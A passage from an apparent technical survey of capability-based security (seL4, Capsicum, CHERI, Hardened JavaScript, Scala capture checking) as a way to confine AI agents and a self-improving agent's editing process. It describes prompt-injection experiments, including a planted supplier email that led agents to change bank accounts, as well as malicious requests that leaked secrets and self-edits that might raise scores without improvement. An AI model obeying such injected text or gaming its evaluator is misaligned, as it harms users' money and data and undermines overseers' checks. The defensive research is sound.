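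Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone, in *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, described the kernel's access control as a take-grant system and gave a machine-checked proof that its safety is decidable. Their proof covered a specification, not the kernel's code. In 2011, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues extended the guarantee to the code in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*. They had twice failed to prove directly that the kernel follows the take-grant rules, because one seL4 call does the work of several take-grant steps, and a capability needed for the next step may move or disappear partway through. They succeeded by comparing the kernel with a fixed policy instead.

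The policy, p, is a set of triples of the form (A, right, B), where A and B are components. For the example it might contain (proposer, Write, draft) and (proposer, Read, logs), with no triple from the proposer to the evaluator. Two definitions connect the policy to the machine:

- refined(p, s) holds if every right present in the machine's state s appears in p, and p meets certain conditions described below.
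- integrity(p, s₀, s₁) holds if every change between the states s₀ and s₁ is one that p allows the current component to make.

The theorem has two halves. For any call to the kernel that starts in state s₀ and ends in state s₁:

- Integrity: refined(p, s₀) ⟹ integrity(p, s₀, s₁)
- Authority confinement: refined(p, s₀) ⟹ refined(p, s₁)

If the rights on the machine fit the policy when a program calls the kernel, the call changes only what the policy lets that program change, and the rights still fit the policy afterwards. So the same guarantee applies to the next call. Sewell and colleagues also prove that integrity is transitive, so a series of allowed steps adds up to an allowed change. Between calls, the processor's memory hardware stops a program from writing to memory that the kernel has not made available to it.

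For the example, this means that the proposer can't alter the evaluator by any sequence of kernel calls, whatever program it runs.

The conditions on the policy exclude any design in which the component currently running has full control over another. If one component can send capabilities to another over a channel, the policy must give each full control over the other, which in effect makes them a single component. The theorem, like the reach calculation, therefore treats the proposer and the runner as one if the channel between them can carry capabilities, but they can remain separate if it carries only text.

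The host breaks the first condition because it controls everything. Sewell and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks that must stay separate. A small trusted manager in the device shuts down the old router, starts a fresh one and connects it to the chosen network. They apply the theorem while untrusted components run. When the manager runs, they instead reason directly about its code, then apply the theorem again under whatever policy the manager has set up. A host that replaces the proposer every round would need the same analysis. Brecknell (2022) writes in *Explaining the seL4 integrity theorems* that, for systems that change as they run, someone must prove that the trusted components set up well-formed policies for the components below them.

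### What the proof assumes

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions for the guarantee. The hardware must work correctly, and so must the hand-written assembly code, which is about 340 lines on Arm processors and a similar amount on others. The code that starts the kernel, which is about 1,200 lines, must leave it in a correct initial state. Any devices that access memory directly must not misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel. This last condition could be a problem for a machine that runs an AI model locally, since graphics processors access memory directly. According to the Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version covers the hardware that can confine such devices.

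The proofs also don't cover timing channels, through which one program can infer another's secrets from how long operations take. This gap affects only the confidentiality proof, which is about reading. The proofs can therefore guarantee that the proposer never rewrites the test answers, but they can't rule out that it learns them through timing.

All this applies only to particular builds of the kernel on particular processors, and Heiser notes that the proofs cover only a single processor core. Their coverage is growing, and the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors were completed in 2026, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. The same page announces seL4 17.0.0, which fixes problems in unverified builds and in code outside the proofs' scope, including a number that the AI company Anthropic had reported.

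Proof takes a lot of work, though less for later properties. Heiser puts the first proof, that the kernel's 8,500 lines of code match its specification, at 11 person-years. Sewell and colleagues built on that work to prove the two access-control theorems in about ten person-months.

### AI agents on seL4

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, ran teams of language-model agents on the kernel, apparently for the first time. Each agent and each tool runs in its own protection domain, a program with its own memory and capabilities. An agent queries the model for its next step, and if the model returns a tool call, the call goes through only if the agent's domain holds a capability for that tool.

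The main example is a team of agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. One agent reads email, another checks invoices, a third approves payments, a fourth makes them and a coordinator deals with the user. The bank tool has separate capabilities for approving and for paying, so no single agent can do both. When an agent calls a tool, the kernel attaches an identifying number, called a badge, that the agent can't change, so the team's ledger shows which agent did what. Agents hand work to one another through shared memory, which carries text but no capabilities.

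Alhindi writes the permissions in a short policy file, and a program turns it into a full description of the system, which nobody can change after the machine starts. The description of the payments team has 22 protection domains, 43 channels and 74 memory regions. The report that lists every capability has 60,207 lines, too many to check by eye.

### Checking a whole team before it starts

Because the description is complete and fixed, Alhindi can run a reach calculation on it. This one tracks text instead of rights. It builds on the Rule of Two, a rule of thumb from Meta for limiting the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

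- U: it reads untrusted text.
- P: it can see private data.
- C: it can change something or send something out.

Each agent on the payments team obeys the rule. But text moves between agents, so the check draws an arrow from x to y whenever x can write something that y can read. R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach along these arrows, and R(P) is the same for private data. F(a) is the set of functions that agent a can call. The team breaks the rule if

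∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) includes a function of type C

Before the team ran, the check showed that four of its five agents fail this test. A supplier's email can reach the invoice agent, which passes text to the coordinator and writes notes in the ledger. The approval and payment agents read the ledger. All four agents can also see private data and take action.

To test whether the danger was real, Alhindi wrote an email that appeared to come from a regular supplier, with a valid invoice and an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The mailbox also held two harmless invoices. Alhindi then ran the original team 40 times, along with a corrected team in which a simple parser replaced the email agent and passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier.

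| Outcome in 40 runs | Original team | Corrected team |
|---|---|---|
| The note reached the coordinator | 23 | 0 |
| A supplier's account changed | 7 | 0 |
| Money went to the attacker | 0 | 0 |

In one of the seven runs, the coordinator also replaced the accounts of the two honest suppliers. No money was lost because the approvals had already recorded the old accounts, but the next payment would have gone to the new ones.

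The zeros for the corrected team follow from its design, since no model receives the note. But they hold only if the parser passes on nothing but checked fields, an assumption the check doesn't test. A parser that let a sentence through in the supplier's name field would reopen the path, and the graph would look the same. Sewell and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits which memory a component can write to, and the parser is allowed to write to its own output.

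### Attacks on agents with limited tools

Alhindi also tested the kernel's limits on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection. The benchmark gives an agent tasks such as paying a bill, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. Alhindi used the banking and Slack parts, with 249 attack cases and 37 tasks without an attack, and ran everything three times.

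One version of the agent had capabilities for every function, and the other had capabilities only for the functions the current task needed. The model received the full list of functions in both versions, so a fooled model could still try to call a forbidden one.

| | All functions | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 68% | 58% |
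| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Attacks succeeded 52% of the time on the ordinary benchmark, without seL4, so moving the agent to seL4 made little difference until Alhindi restricted the agent's capabilities. The fooled model then made 2,095 calls to functions it held no capability for, and the kernel refused every one.

Alhindi describes the loss in completed tasks as not significant (p = 0.267 without an attack). But with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real loss of ten percentage points. Some loss is expected, because the model sometimes tries to call a function that the reference solution doesn't use, and the kernel blocks that call too.

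The 7% figure partly reflects the model's failures, since a fooled model doesn't always finish the attack. Alhindi therefore replaced the model with a script that makes every call the attacker wants. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when all functions were available. When the script was limited to the task's functions, the kernel blocked 181 of those 248 attacks (73%), and 67 succeeded.

This result is more useful for judging a guard because it doesn't depend on how easily a particular model is fooled. A developer could also have predicted it from the list of grants. An attack by the script fails if it needs any function that the task doesn't, and the 67 attacks that succeeded needed only functions the agent legitimately held, such as the one for sending money.

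The 73% is a favorable estimate, partly because Alhindi took the grants from the benchmark's solution to each task, so each agent held exactly the functions that a solution needs. A developer who has to choose grants before seeing the task would probably allow more. The study also covers only two of the benchmark's four parts. It used gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, and a newer one might be harder to fool, or more effective once fooled. That uncertainty affects the 48% and the 7% but not the result for the script.

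seL4's proofs also don't fully cover the setup Alhindi tested, which was a debug build on an emulated 64-bit Arm machine. It used a scheduling feature whose correctness proof was finished for 64-bit RISC-V processors in July but still in progress for 64-bit Arm, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). The layer that turns the system description into running domains is only partly verified, and Trustworthy Systems' *Verifying seL4 Microkit-based systems* lists a missing link between that layer's proofs and the kernel's. In the benchmark runs, the tools ran outside seL4 on an ordinary host, which accepted calls that carried a signed ticket from the seL4 side. The results show that the mechanism worked in these tests, but they don't prove that the whole system is secure.

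### From using tools to editing an agent

Alhindi's study tests tool use, and no agent in it edits itself or another agent. The kernel should refuse unauthorized edits as it refuses unauthorized tool calls, because a capability to write to a search tool works like a capability to call a bank function. If the proposer has no capability to write to the evaluator, the kernel will refuse the attempt, whatever led the model to try.

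If every tool ran in its own protection domain, badges would also let the evaluator process ignore a false "all tests passed" in the logs, because the message would carry the number of the tool that wrote it.

The whole-team check would need changes to cover the proposer and the runner. The proposer writes tools for the runner, but no agent on the payments team can change a program that another agent runs. The graph would therefore need arrows for code as well as text, like the extra line in the reach calculation. The set of domains would also have to change as the proposer invents new tools, but Alhindi's check requires a system that stays fixed after it starts. Because the example runs in rounds, the host could build a new fixed system for each round and run the check before starting it, provided the proposer can't edit the policy file or the check.

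Text is harder to deal with because the score, and therefore what the host installs, is supposed to depend on the proposer's edits. A check that follows every arrow will find a path from the proposer to the host in any working design. The check can't distinguish edits that improve the agent from edits that only raise the score, so a developer still has to examine how the evaluator process produces its scores.

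## Capability systems in operating systems, processors and programming languages

seL4 is one of many capability systems. Since the 1970s, engineers have put capabilities into operating systems, processors and programming languages. These systems differ in what a capability is made of and in what stops a program from forging one.

| System | What a capability is made of | What stops forgery |
|---|---|---|
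| KeyKOS and EROS (operating systems) | A kernel record of an object and its permitted uses | Programs see only a register number |
| Capsicum (part of FreeBSD) | An open file with a list of permitted operations | The kernel keeps the table of open files |
| Fuchsia (operating system) | A handle to a kernel object, with rights | The kernel keeps the table of handles |
| CHERI (processors) | A 128-bit pointer with bounds and permissions | A separate tag bit, which ordinary writes clear |
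| E, Joe-E, Caja, Hardened JavaScript | An ordinary object reference | The language can't turn data into a reference |
| WebAssembly's system interface | A number that stands for an open file or folder | The runtime keeps the table |
| Scala 3 in safe mode | An object reference that also appears in the program's types | The compiler rejects code that could forge or hide one |

Any of these systems could help enforce the proposer's row of the access matrix. They differ far more in how much existing software has to change, and this seems to have strongly affected which ones people use.

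### KeyKOS and EROS

Norm Hardy, who described the confused deputy, also helped to develop KeyKOS, first called GNOSIS, at Tymshare. It ran on IBM's System/370 mainframes from 1977. It was meant to let mutually hostile users share a machine safely and still collaborate in ways they controlled, according to a message quoted on a mailing list by the Linux developer Alan Cox (1999). KeyKOS could imitate IBM's operating systems, so it could confine a whole environment of existing mainframe programs.

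EROS, a research successor to KeyKOS for ordinary PC processors, began in 1991 at the University of Pennsylvania. According to slides by Shapiro, Smith and Farber, each object has a version number. If the system deletes an object and reuses its space, the number changes and old capabilities stop working. Bachmann explains in *Fast capability transfer* (2008) that programs on KeyKOS and EROS could refer to capabilities only through a small, fixed set of registers, which made lookups fast.

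Both systems regularly saved their whole state to disk, including running programs, and EROS could recover from a crash in under 30 seconds. This is convenient for users but makes it harder to cut off a self-editing agent's access. A restart on Unix ends every process and so removes its references, but an old proposer on EROS would come back after a power cut with all its references. The host would have to end the proposer or revoke its references explicitly.

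*EROS* (Shapiro, Smith and Farber, 1999) found that basic operations such as message passing generally took about as long as similar ones in Linux, although many engineers had expected capabilities to make a system slow. The tests measured single operations, so they don't show how fast a full application would run, and few applications existed to test. Shapiro (1999) reported in June that EROS was quite fast but had "minimal applications" and still lacked standard internet software.

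Theodore Ts'o, a Linux developer who posted as tytso (1999), explained why capability systems would have few applications. Unix programs use a standard interface, POSIX, in which they open files by name. With capabilities, the calls for opening, deleting and renaming files and for accepting network connections all need an extra argument. Ts'o welcomed the change for security, since a program could no longer use an administrator's rights by accident, but it broke compatibility with existing software. KeyKOS's last release came in 1988. Work on EROS stopped in 2005, and nobody had deployed it in the real world.

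### Capsicum

In *Capsicum* (2010), Watson, Anderson and colleagues tried to add capabilities to Unix while keeping existing software working. They started from the file descriptor, a number that the Unix kernel gives a program when the program opens a file. A descriptor is already much like a capability, because a program can't forge one but can pass it to another program. However, it grants too much access, since even a read-only descriptor lets a program try to change the file's access settings. Capsicum therefore attaches a list of rights to each descriptor, chosen from about 60 possible rights, and a program can remove rights from the list but not add them.

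Narrow descriptors are of little use if the program can still open any file by name. Capsicum therefore adds a call, "cap_enter", that puts a process into capability mode. In this mode, the process can't name files by their full paths, other processes by their numbers or computers by their network addresses. It can't leave the mode, and any process it starts is also in it. It can still open the files in a folder if it holds a descriptor for that folder. The host could give the proposer a descriptor for the draft's folder, and the proposer couldn't name the evaluator's folder.

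Capsicum also refuses any path containing "..", which means "the folder above". If it blocked ".." only at the top of the permitted folder, two cooperating programs could escape it by moving folders around while the kernel was checking a path.

The shortest example is tcpdump, a tool that displays network traffic and has a long history of security bugs. It opens a network device and then reads from it in a loop, so Watson and colleagues could add two lines just before the loop:

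```
if (cap_enter() < 0)
    error("cap_enter: %s", pcap_strerror(errno));
```

An attacker who takes over tcpdump with a malformed packet can then no longer open the user's files. But the process could still read what the user typed at the terminal, so Watson and colleagues added a few more lines to prevent that. Calling "cap_enter" also stopped tcpdump from showing the names of computers, because the standard library that looks them up opens a settings file at the first lookup, and by then tcpdump could no longer open files. Watson and colleagues had to pass these lookups to a separate helper process.

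The library had been relying on ambient authority that was not visible in tcpdump's own code. This problem is common enough that FreeBSD now includes a set of such helpers, called Casper. *Enhancing Casper Security* (AsiaBSDCon, 2026) describes these helpers, which look up names, connect to the network and open files for programs in capability mode. A helper runs outside that mode, so it needs its own limits on what it will do for each program, or it becomes a confused deputy.

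The gzip compression tool was harder to adapt, because one program both opened the user's files and ran the risky compression code. Separating the two took 409 lines, about 16% of gzip's source code. The new version was at first faster than the original because Watson and colleagues had forgotten to pass the user's chosen compression level to the confined part. After they fixed this, Capsicum added about 2.4 milliseconds each time gzip started. Once a program was running, using a capability instead of a plain descriptor added about 0.06 microseconds per call.

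The Chromium web browser needed only about 100 new lines of code because its developers had already split it into processes. Its Windows sandbox had 22,350 lines and could still let a web page's process contact any server on the internet.

Capsicum has been part of the standard FreeBSD kernel since version 10.0, according to the University of Cambridge's *Capsicum* page, and several of FreeBSD's own tools use it. Other software has adopted it less consistently. In August 2025, a proposal to sandbox Firefox with it (val's *Implement sandboxing on FreeBSD with Capsicum*) was still open after five years and had nobody assigned to it.

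Capsicum also needs upkeep as FreeBSD grows. In 2010, programs in capability mode could read about 30 of 3,000 system settings. The current manual page, *CAPSICUM(4)*, puts the figure at about 60 of more than 15,000. Capsicum blocks every setting that nobody has approved, so the 12,000 new ones were off limits by default.

Google's Fuchsia had no older programs of its own to support, so its designers could use capabilities throughout. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, write that it represents all system resources as objects, which programs use through unforgeable handles. A program can access only the folders and services that its parent has passed to it, and there is no common file system. Google has used Fuchsia in its Nest Hub smart displays since 2021.

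### How CHERI checks a pointer

These operating systems separate processes from each other, but all the code inside a process normally shares the same memory, so the evaluator process can't safely load the proposer's tools. CHERI, a processor design that the University of Cambridge and SRI International began in 2010, can separate parts of a program within a single process.

On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just a 64-bit number that gives a location in memory. A CHERI pointer is 128 bits long. Davis (2026), in *Bringing memory safety to BSD with CHERI*, explains that it contains the 64-bit address, an upper and a lower bound in compressed form, and permissions such as read and write. The processor also keeps a one-bit tag for each pointer, separate from the data. When a program tries to access n bytes at address a, with r as the kind of access, the basic check is:

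allowed ⟺ tag = 1, r ∈ permissions, lower ≤ a, and a + n ≤ upper

Suppose the evaluator process gives a tool a pointer to a working area that runs from address 2000 up to 3000, where the answers start. A request to read 8 bytes at address 2996 would run past 3000, so the processor raises an error before it reads anything.

Programs constantly make new pointers from old ones, for example to refer to one item in a list. Moore (2025), in *About CHERI*, lists the rules for doing this. A valid pointer can come only from another valid pointer, and the new one can't have wider bounds or greater permissions:

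lower′ ≥ lower, upper′ ≤ upper, permissions′ ⊆ permissions

If a program overwrites any part of a pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the pointer stops working. This prevents a program from guessing a memory address and using it as a pointer, which ordinary C++ allows. The program can still store the number 3000, but it can't use the number as a pointer because the tag is missing.

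CHERI controls only the machine code that runs on the processor. Many agents and their tools are Python programs run by a single interpreter. The interpreter needs pointers to all the objects in those programs, so CHERI can't let it read the answers for the evaluator and block the same read for the tool. To block it, a developer would have to run the tool in a second interpreter, inside its own compartment (a part of the process that starts with only the pointers it was given).

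### Revoking pointers

A CHERI pointer doesn't expire, and there is no forwarder to switch off. If a program frees some memory and then reuses it, an old pointer to that memory would reveal the new contents. Attackers often exploit this kind of error, known as use-after-free. CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors, therefore keeps freed memory in quarantine. It periodically searches the program's memory for old pointers into the quarantined areas and clears their tags, after which the memory is safe to reuse.

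Because the processor marks every valid pointer, the system can find unrecorded copies. The search takes time, though, and stale pointers keep working until it finishes. *PICASSO* (2026) reported an average slowdown of 11% for CheriBSD's scheme and 5% for its own replacement on a standard set of benchmark programs. *CHERI-D* (2026), using the integer programs from the same set, measured 13.3% for CheriBSD's scheme, 5.8% for PICASSO and 1.6% for a new design that stores an identifying number with each object, similar to EROS's version numbers. These slowdowns are from revocation alone and are in addition to any overhead from CHERI itself.

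### What CHERI costs and prevents

The basic overhead comes from the longer pointers. According to *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026), doubling pointer size halves the number of pointers that fit in the processor's fast cache memory, which can slow work that follows many pointers. Plain copying of data showed no notable slowdown.

CHERI's overall effect on performance is hard to quantify. Schmitz, Gautam and colleagues (November 2026), in *TechReport*, called it "understudied" because no existing simulator modelled a CHERI processor in enough detail. In *Biting the CHERI bullet*, Faily (2025) found during a year-long trial for Britain's Ministry of Defence that one popular networking framework at times handled 35% less traffic. The teams couldn't tell how much of their losses came from CHERI, the experimental processor or their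 own mistakes in adapting the software.

Davis, who works for a company that develops CHERI software, describes a useful test of CHERI. Organisers of a US government contest in finding software flaws had put 14 memory errors into the web server nginx, without knowing about CHERI. One was in code that doesn't run on FreeBSD. CHERI prevented attackers from using the other 13 to take over the server, although three did not stop the program at once and one of those could still leak some information.

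The flaws in this contest were all memory errors, but real flaws are more varied. Jenkinson (2024), also from the company, studied nginx's past security flaws and estimated that CHERI's memory protection would have dealt with about 46% of them, or 61% if nginx's modules were also put in separate compartments. Many of the others involved requests that used up the server's resources, which CHERI doesn't limit. In the self-improving agent, CHERI could stop a malformed log entry from corrupting the host's memory, but it couldn't stop the host from installing a bad edit because of a mistake in its logic.

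### CHERI hardware in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Arm delivered Morello, a research processor that adds CHERI to one of its server designs, according to *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026). Arm produced only a limited number of boards. A smaller variant called CHERIoT, for embedded devices, reached version 1.0 in November 2025. The first chips based on it had arrived by March 2026, according to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), whose author co-founded the company that makes them. They run at up to 250 MHz, far slower than a laptop processor.

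Larger designs exist mostly as plans that a manufacturer could build. Codasip offers a 64-bit CHERI processor design for license, and the non-profit lowRISC has published an open one that can run Linux (*CHERI Mocha memory safe compute subsystem is now open*, 2026). The CHERI Alliance, an industry group that promotes the technology, found in its *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) that most activity was still in evaluation, prototypes or early pilots. It listed the shortage of production chips among the main barriers. An engineer who wanted to run a self-improving agent's host on CHERI in 2026 would therefore probably have to use a research board or a simulated processor.

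Software is further along. Davis and colleagues plan to include CHERI support in FreeBSD 16. They had the kernel running on Morello by June 2026 and scheduled work on compartments for October 2026 to February 2027.

### Plugins and other borrowed code

Plugins are the closest precedent, among the uses of capabilities, for a program that accepts changes to itself. The host loads outside code, often into its own process, and that code is supposed to improve one feature without changing the rest. The proposer is a harder case than most plugin authors because it receives its score after every round and can keep trying.

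Programming languages can confine such code without special hardware. Mark Miller and others designed the language E around object capabilities in the 1990s, so newly loaded code starts with no access to files or the network. Watson and colleagues mention two systems that grew out of E, the CapDesk desktop and the DARPA Browser. In CapDesk, a program got access to a file when the user chose that file in a dialog box, so granting access took no more effort than opening a document. But using E meant writing software in a new language, which few people did.

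Joe-E, which Adrian Mettler, David Wagner and Tyler Close published in 2010, is a restricted version of Java. A checker rejects programs that use the unsafe parts of the language, such as variables that any code can read and change. Joe-E also hides library functions that would let any caller open files. Programmers keep their usual compiler and tools, but someone has to review each Java library before they can use it.

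Google's Caja did something similar for JavaScript, the language of web pages. It let a website include a small program from a stranger, such as a game or a calendar, without letting that program read the rest of the page. Caja rewrote each program to add checks before running it. But web browsers kept changing, and Caja had to account for each new feature that might let a program escape these restrictions. Google retired it in January 2021, explaining that nobody had kept it up to date with research on web security and that people had reported several vulnerabilities.

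Miller and other Caja developers continued this work in Hardened JavaScript, which can run most programs without rewriting them. In ordinary JavaScript, all the code in a program shares the same built-in functions, and any of it can alter them. A plugin could replace the list-sorting function with one that also copies every list it receives. Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in functions at the start, then loads each plugin into a compartment that contains only the names the host supplies.

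The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses Hardened JavaScript for its plugins and its dependencies, the third-party packages its code relies on. Most programs give all their rights to every dependency, although a typical JavaScript program may have hundreds of dependencies. MetaMask instead uses a policy file to specify which packages may access the network or other sensitive functions. A self-improving agent that installs packages for its tools has the same problem, since each package may bring in code that neither the proposer nor any person has read.

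WebAssembly, a code format that browsers and servers can run, applies the capability idea to programs written in many languages. A WebAssembly program can call only the outside functions that its host provides. Its system interface, WASI, handles files much as Capsicum does. The host opens a folder in advance and gives the program a number that stands for it, and the program can open only what is inside that folder. Existing C programs often need few changes, because the standard library translates ordinary file names into requests relative to these folders.

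The Cosmos blockchain toolkit is designed on the expectation that some of its modules will be faulty or malicious, and a host should expect the same of the proposer's tools. Each module keeps its data behind an object called a keeper, and another module can change that data only if the application's developer passes it a suitable keeper. A diagram of which modules hold which keepers therefore shows what a new module could affect. The toolkit can encourage this object-capability style, but developers write the modules in Go, which doesn't enforce it and lets any code import the file library.

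### Tracking capabilities with a compiler

Most of these systems check a program while it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check an AI agent's code before it runs. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools one at a time, and a compiler rejects any program that might use a capability in a way that its types don't allow.

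A type tells the compiler what kind of value something is, such as a number or text. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, adds to the type a list of the capabilities that the value might hold. For example, a function that takes some text and writes it to a file f has the type "String ->{f} Unit". "String" is the text, "{f}" is the list of captured capabilities, and "Unit" means that the function returns nothing useful. A function with an empty list is called pure. It can calculate a result from its input, but it can't write to a file or contact the network.

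Odersky and colleagues give an example in which an agent tries to keep a capability for longer than it should:

```
def requestFileSystem[T](root: String)
    (block: FileSystem^ => T): T

val bad = requestFileSystem("/data"): fs =>
  () => fs.access("secret.txt").read()

bad()
```

The first two lines define a function that opens a folder, passes a capability for it to a block of code, and withdraws the capability when the block ends. The mark "^" makes the compiler track the capability. In the next two lines, the agent asks for the folder "/data" and receives the capability "fs". Its block returns a new function that would read the secret file later, instead of reading it immediately. The last line is an attempt to call that function after the block has ended.

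The compiler rejects the program. The returned function has captured "fs", so its type must mention "fs". But that name exists only inside the block, so the result type T, which code outside the block must also understand, can't refer to it. Hiding the function inside a list or another object would fail for the same reason. A forwarder would stop the same program when it tried to read the file, but the compiler stops it before it runs.

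This suits a host that must decide whether to install an edit. When the proposer submits a new search tool, the host could require a type that captures only a read-only view of the user's project. If the tool also captured the network or the logs, the compiler would reject it before the runner used it. Every new version would go through the same check.

The agent can't use all of Scala, since some features would let it hide a capability from the compiler. A "safe mode" forbids these features, such as forcing a value into a different type. It also forbids global functions unless they are safe themselves, so the agent can't import a file library by name. A library's programmer can still mark code as safe without the compiler verifying it, and that code then becomes part of the trusted base.

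### Secrets that an agent can use but not read

The same method can protect confidentiality. The agent receives secret text inside a container called Classified, which resembles Morris's sealed box but lets the agent work with the contents by supplying a pure function. The library applies the function to the secret and puts the result in another sealed container. The function can't send the secret anywhere because it holds no capabilities. If the agent prints the container, it sees only asterisks, while the user sees the real text in a separate terminal.

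Odersky and colleagues argue that an ordinary sandbox, including WebAssembly, can't stop an agent from leaking private data through actions it is allowed to take. An agent may have one legitimate reason to read a private file and another to send text to a model in the cloud. A sandbox that allows both actions can't stop the agent from sending the file's contents to that model.

To test their system, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 hidden attacks, making 120 trials, and added 11 malicious requests directly from the user. Each agent did all the trials twice, once with the secrets sealed and once in plain text.

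| Trials in which no secret leaked | Sealed | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, hidden attacks | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, hidden attacks | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |

When the secrets were in plain text, MiniMax leaked them in 8 of the 11 malicious requests and Claude in 2. With sealed secrets, neither model leaked anything, and MiniMax completed 90.0% of its ordinary tasks and Claude 99.2%. The design should prevent every leak, so the experiment is mainly a search for mistakes in the compiler and library. A stronger model, or a person who knew Scala well, might search more thoroughly. On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi used with seL4, the system blocked all but one of the attacks.

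Writing Scala didn't make the agents noticeably worse. In simulated customer service, three models each did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax's success rate fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of about five problems. The shared library took about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each customer service domain took a few hundred more.

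The most serious gap for a coding agent is that the Scala compiler can't check what external commands do, and coding agents constantly run test programs and version-control tools. Unless the host also uses a sandbox, the only protection is a list of permitted commands. The system also doesn't prevent leaks through timing channels. Computer-checked proofs exist for the basic rules of capture checking, but Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own.

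### Moving existing software to capabilities

The number of changed lines is a misleading measure of how hard it is to adapt a program. Davis reports that moving Chromium to CHERI has changed about 12,000 of its 27 million lines, or 0.045%. V8, the part that runs JavaScript, needed changes to about 0.8% of its 2 million lines, presumably in part because it generates machine code while it runs. By mid-2026 the work had taken about 18 staff-months, and the browser was close to usable. Rewriting Chromium in a safer language would have taken far longer.

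In Faily's trial, fifteen teams from companies and universities spent up to 12 months moving defence-related software to Morello boards. One team changed or added only 49 lines for a library of 216,650 lines. However, finding the right lines was sometimes slow, and much of the trouble lay outside the teams' own code. One team couldn't install a Python package because it depended on numpy and scipy, which nobody had adapted to CheriBSD. Another found that a common build tool used pointer size to tell 32-bit machines from 64-bit ones, a method that didn't work with CHERI's 128-bit pointers.

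The teams had particular difficulty with compartments, which matter most for separating an agent's parts. They couldn't find enough documentation or realistic examples, and at a public meeting they saw no agreement on what the term meant. One team copied a design from sample code without understanding its benefits. Faily also warns that the compiler's default settings give weaker protection for the sake of compatibility. The CHERI Alliance replied in *Recent advances in CHERI enhancing stability, maturity, and accessibility* that CheriBSD's compartments and its protection against use-after-free are now mature.

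Alhindi and Hallett watched nine people who knew C as each tried to adapt an 89-line program to CHERI. All nine had read the introductory guides and could explain what a capability was, because the researchers had turned away four others who couldn't. All nine fixed the first of the compiler's two warnings, but only six fixed the second.

The second warning was about a pointer stored in an ordinary integer variable. On CHERI this removes the tag, so the program crashes when it uses the pointer. The programmer has to correct the variable's type in every function the pointer passes through. Correcting only one function makes the warning disappear, but the program still crashes. Five participants were confident that the warnings wouldn't affect the running program. When it crashed, many started changing types at random, which Alhindi and Hallett call "floundering". One participant said, "I'm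 charging around just hoping to change things!" Nine people are too few to estimate how common this is, but even this well-prepared group found it hard to apply what they knew.

The language models in Odersky and colleagues' customer service tests had less trouble with compiler errors. They had to rewrite at most 8% of their programs, usually once or twice. They had a small library and clear instructions, so the comparison with CHERI is loose. They also couldn't turn off a check or grant a wider right, as a developer tired of errors can, so they could get past the compiler only by changing their own code.

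## Dividing a self-improving agent into editable and protected parts

Before an engineer can give an editing process capabilities for parts of an agent, someone has to decide which parts it may change. The example agent keeps its evaluator, permission file, logs and weights out of the proposer's reach. The real systems described below also protect the evaluator, but they differ in whether they protect the improvement code, the model's settings and the choice of test tasks. They enforce their limits mostly with sandboxes and file permissions instead of capabilities.

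The idea is a little older than these systems. Patrik Christen's *Curb Your Self-Modifying Code* (2022) describes a prototype in which a program could change only specific regions of its own code.

### Where seven systems draw the line

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of the versions it produces. In each round, one of the archived versions writes a changed copy of itself, and the system tests the copy on programming tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that one step stays fixed, in which a handwritten program uses the test results and the agent's code to produce an instruction on what to improve.

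HyperAgents, their extension of this system, makes that step editable too. Each version combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites both agents. The meta agent starts with one tool for running shell commands and another for editing files. It receives the locations of the code and earlier test results, and the number of rounds left. The language model and the evaluation procedure stay fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing a parent version is fixed too. Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify even its parent selection and evaluation, but they fixed the parent rule to isolate the effect of the other edits.

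*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the editing agent write anywhere in a single folder and nowhere else. The folder holds seven kinds of component: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that manages context and recovers from errors), skills, settings for sub-agents and long-term memory. The agent can read but not change the records of past runs, the program that makes those records, the verifier that scores them and the model's settings.

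*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several agents work on the same open-ended problem, such as making a piece of code run in fewer processor cycles. Each agent edits its own copy of the solution. In terms of the earlier equations, the agents mostly change the software z, but they also change the agent A, because they share a folder of notes and reusable procedures that guide later attempts. The grading program is in a private directory, and agents can only ask for a score.

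Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their proof-finding methods, prompts, tools and improvement logic. A fixed program around these editable parts does everything that determines the score.

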